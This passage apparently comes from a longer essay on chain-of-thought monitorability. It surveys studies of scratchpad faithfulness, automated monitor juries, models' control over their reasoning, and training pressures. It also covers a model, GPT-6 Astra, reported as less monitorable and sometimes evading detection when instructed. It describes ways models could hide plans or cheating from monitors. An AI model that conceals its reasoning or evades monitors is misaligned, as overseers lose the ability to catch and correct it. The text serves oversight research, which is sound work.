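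In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified internal concepts that were active both when the model reasoned in writing and when it answered directly. They then removed these concepts and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. The drop varied greatly between layers and was largest in the middle to late ones. Measures of how well the concepts matched did not reliably predict its size, so, as with probes, an intervention was still needed to test whether the concepts affected the answer.

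A perfectly faithful scratchpad can still contain bad reasoning, as *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out. A faithful record of bad reasoning is often useful to overseers, because it shows them the model's actual mistake and gives them a chance to correct it.

### What a reader can learn from it

An overseer may not need a scratchpad to be completely faithful. A scratchpad that leaves out half of the model's computation is still useful if it includes the harmful parts of the plan, such as deleting backups.

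The most encouraging finding is from 2025, when Scott Emmons and others found that models struggle to hide their reasoning from a monitor if the task is hard enough to require writing. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, built on this at Google DeepMind with a cheaper test that developers could run before releasing a model. A second language model grades each scratchpad from 0 to 4 on legibility, meaning whether a person could follow it, and on coverage, meaning whether it contains all the reasoning that a person would need to reach the same answer. They used hard exam questions and puzzles, and graded only correct answers:

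| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 99.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9% | 97.9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7% | 96.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3% | 95.3% |

When the researchers encoded scratchpads or filled them with nonsense, the grader's legibility scores fell to between 0 and 50%. Its coverage scores fell when they removed important steps.

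Like Markovian training, coverage can't rule out that a model solved the problem silently and wrote out a proof afterwards. Emmons and colleagues chose hard tasks to make this unlikely. That works only while models can't do the tasks without writing, so the tasks would have to get harder as no-scratchpad time horizons grow. They also present the scores as a measure of how models behave by default, which can't replace tests of a model that is trying to hide something.

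Even when a scratchpad is complete and readable, a reader can fail to use it correctly. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had three open models look for security flaws in code. In one model, they found an internal direction associated with identifying a flaw and removed it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while removing random directions changed it in five to 11. The difference is modest evidence that the stated reasoning step was connected to the answer.

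They then had three OpenAI models act as a jury and grade each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jurors saw the code, the scratchpad, the model's answer and a reference answer. Their grades for that same model were right 42% of the time, whereas grading every analysis as correct would have been right 53% of the time. Across all three models being graded, the jury recognised only four of 34 incorrect analyses. In one case, it unanimously accepted the incorrect claim that two copies of a string would overflow the space reserved for them, which was exactly big enough.

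Two people given the same material agreed with each other moderately (0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), while the jury's agreement with either was about 0.15. So the material contained at least some of the relevant information, and these monitors failed to use it. But the jury was judging whether an analysis was right, which may be harder than noticing that a model intends to cheat.

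In their second study, a monitor correctly identified when a hint from a supposed authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule based only on the final answer did equally well, so the scratchpad may have added nothing. Any claim that reading scratchpads helps needs a comparison with a method that doesn't read them. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading them can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone.

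### Control over the scratchpad

If models can't control what appears in their scratchpads, they will have difficulty keeping a plan out of them. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues measured this control in 2026 by giving reasoning models problems with an instruction about the scratchpad, such as to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% when similar instructions applied to its final answer.

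Larger models had more control over their chains of thought, but control fell with more reinforcement learning, harder problems and longer reasoning. Giving models a reason to hide their thinking, instead of just asking, made little difference. The researchers were cautiously optimistic, but they did not know why control was so low and recommended that developers keep measuring it. OpenAI announced the results in March under the title *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*.

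The news site Forkast reports that control over the scratchpad rose from 16.1% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% in GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. OpenAI's safety overview confirms the direction of the change.

A high score doesn't mean that a model can conceal an idea, since it could avoid the word "chromosome" and still explain its reasoning about heredity in full. Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in some of OpenAI's tests the models with more control over their scratchpads were no better at getting past monitors. But if a model can't follow instructions about its scratchpad, an overseer has some reason to trust that it isn't deliberately leaving things out. That reason is much weaker for Astra than it was for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

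In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) looked for the causes. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can both increase control. Better text prediction and some architecture changes improve what a model can do without writing. They conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their scratchpads as they get more intelligent.

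Their finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict that of Chen and colleagues. Both could be right if the effect depends on what the training rewards. Training a model to solve hard problems doesn't reward it for following instructions about its scratchpad, whereas training it to follow instructions might carry over to the scratchpad.

### Pressure from training

Training can also unintentionally make the text less informative, most obviously by rewarding scratchpads for looking good. A model penalised for writing "Let's hack" can avoid the penalty either by not hacking or by hacking without writing it.

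Grading only the final output does not completely remove the pressure on the scratchpad. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights produce the scratchpad and the answer, so training a model to write agreeable answers may make its scratchpads more agreeable too. People who rate answers may also see the scratchpads and be influenced by them, and an automated grader trained on those ratings would pass the influence on. A slower effect arises if developers use scratchpads to find and repair training tasks that allow cheating, because the kinds of cheating that remain will tend to be the ones that models don't write about.

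Outcome-based training could make a model's written reasoning drift away from readable English even without any pressure to look good, because it rewards any text that leads to a correct answer, readable or not. Korbak and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models trained this way did drift.

In September 2026, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should document the safety of a large reinforcement-learning run before they continue with it. The Indian Express reports that one of its guidelines is to keep automated graders from seeing a model's step-by-step reasoning. This prevents direct training pressure on the reasoning, but not the indirect pressure that comes from using the same weights to produce the reasoning and the final answer. The guideline is also easy to break by accident. OpenAI had already disclosed that some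 graders mistakenly scored scratchpads while it was training recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis, including its evidence that the mistake did not damage monitorability.

The rule has a drawback, because a grader that can't see the reasoning can't reward good reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that supervising the scratchpad could make some models substantially safer, and they would accept a small loss of monitorability for a large improvement in alignment. They also suggest that developers return to an earlier checkpoint if monitorability falls during training. Another option is to use a smaller model with a longer scratchpad. Inc. Russia describes earlier OpenAI research in which such a model sometimes matched a larger one with a short scratchpad and was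 easier to monitor, but needed more computation.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's statements about Astra are the clearest evidence that monitorability can fall as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to put incriminating information in its scratchpad. OpenAI calls the decrease in monitorability substantial in the model's system card, quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The decrease appeared in OpenAI's standard tests, and Astra sometimes succeeded in avoiding detection when OpenAI instructed it to.

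OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would be consistent with weak confinement, but the risk extends to more tasks as the no-scratchpad time horizon grows.

Astra's architecture may be part of the reason. Fortune (2026) reports that it uses a looped transformer, which runs some of its layers repeatedly, much as the DRC networks do before each move. Looping lets a model do more steps of computation before it writes a token. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) argues that such a model reaches its answer through its internal states, and that any text decoded from them is only a readout. The safety researchers whom Fortune interviewed were less worried about Astra itself than about the precedent it sets. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, urged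 OpenAI to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

Less informative scratchpads also make other safety results harder to read. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 80% of cases, giving 80 flags. Astra's 40 flags could then mean any of the following:

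| Share of Astra's misbehaviour that the monitor catches | Actual cases |
|---|---|
| 80% | 50 |
| 50% | 80 |
| 40% | 100 |

In the last row, Astra behaves no better than Sol. The true result is probably more favourable, because OpenAI's monitors can see actions as well as scratchpads. In a later revision of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and that readers should consider it alongside the limits of monitoring.

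OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that monitoring the scratchpad became less effective in some tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company now evaluates monitorability during training as well as before release. OpenAI has also published much of its test suite so that other developers can report comparable results.

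### Do agents follow written plans?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning in general. Lanham and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, Emmons and colleagues used exam problems and puzzles, and Li and colleagues used code analysis and factual questions. A model can do any of these tasks without choosing a series of actions that each depend on the one before. OpenAI's tests of misbehaviour come closer, since sabotage can require a plan, but they measure whether a monitor catches the misbehaviour, not whether the model carries out the steps it wrote.

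*From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026), the largest study of plans, examined 21,120 attempts by coding agents to fix software problems, using four language models and eight variations of the plan in their instructions. The agents solved more problems with a standard plan and did worse with a poor plan than with none, so the text must have influenced what they did. But they also departed from their plans, and periodic reminders reduced this. Without a plan, they fell back on routines learned in training, which were often incomplete.

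The researchers supplied the plans in that study. *Plans Fade Fast* (2026) has the agent write its own plan, then replays the same actions and observations with the plan deleted. It compares the model's activations in the two versions to measure how much the plan affects them at each later step. This comparison can't yet isolate the effect of the plan's content, because deleting the plan also shortens the text and shifts everything after it. Replacing the plan with filler of the same length, or shuffling its steps, would help separate these effects.

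If a written plan's influence on an agent fades after a few steps, the agent may no longer be following the plan that an overseer approved at the start, even if it wrote the plan in good faith. Asking for a fresh plan every few steps would help, and it would give the overseer more chances to compare what the agent wrote with what it did.

Plans are easier to check than other reasoning because an overseer can compare them with what the agent does. An overseer usually can't tell whether a model chose an answer for the reason it gave, but can tell whether an agent that planned to copy the records, test the copy and then close the old accounts did those things in that order. In Valmeekam and colleagues' mazes, anyone could confirm that a route avoided the walls, even if the written search did not support it. The check does not reveal what the agent left out of the plan, such as its reason for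 keeping one account open. It also comes too late for an irreversible step, unless the overseer requires the agent to get approval first.
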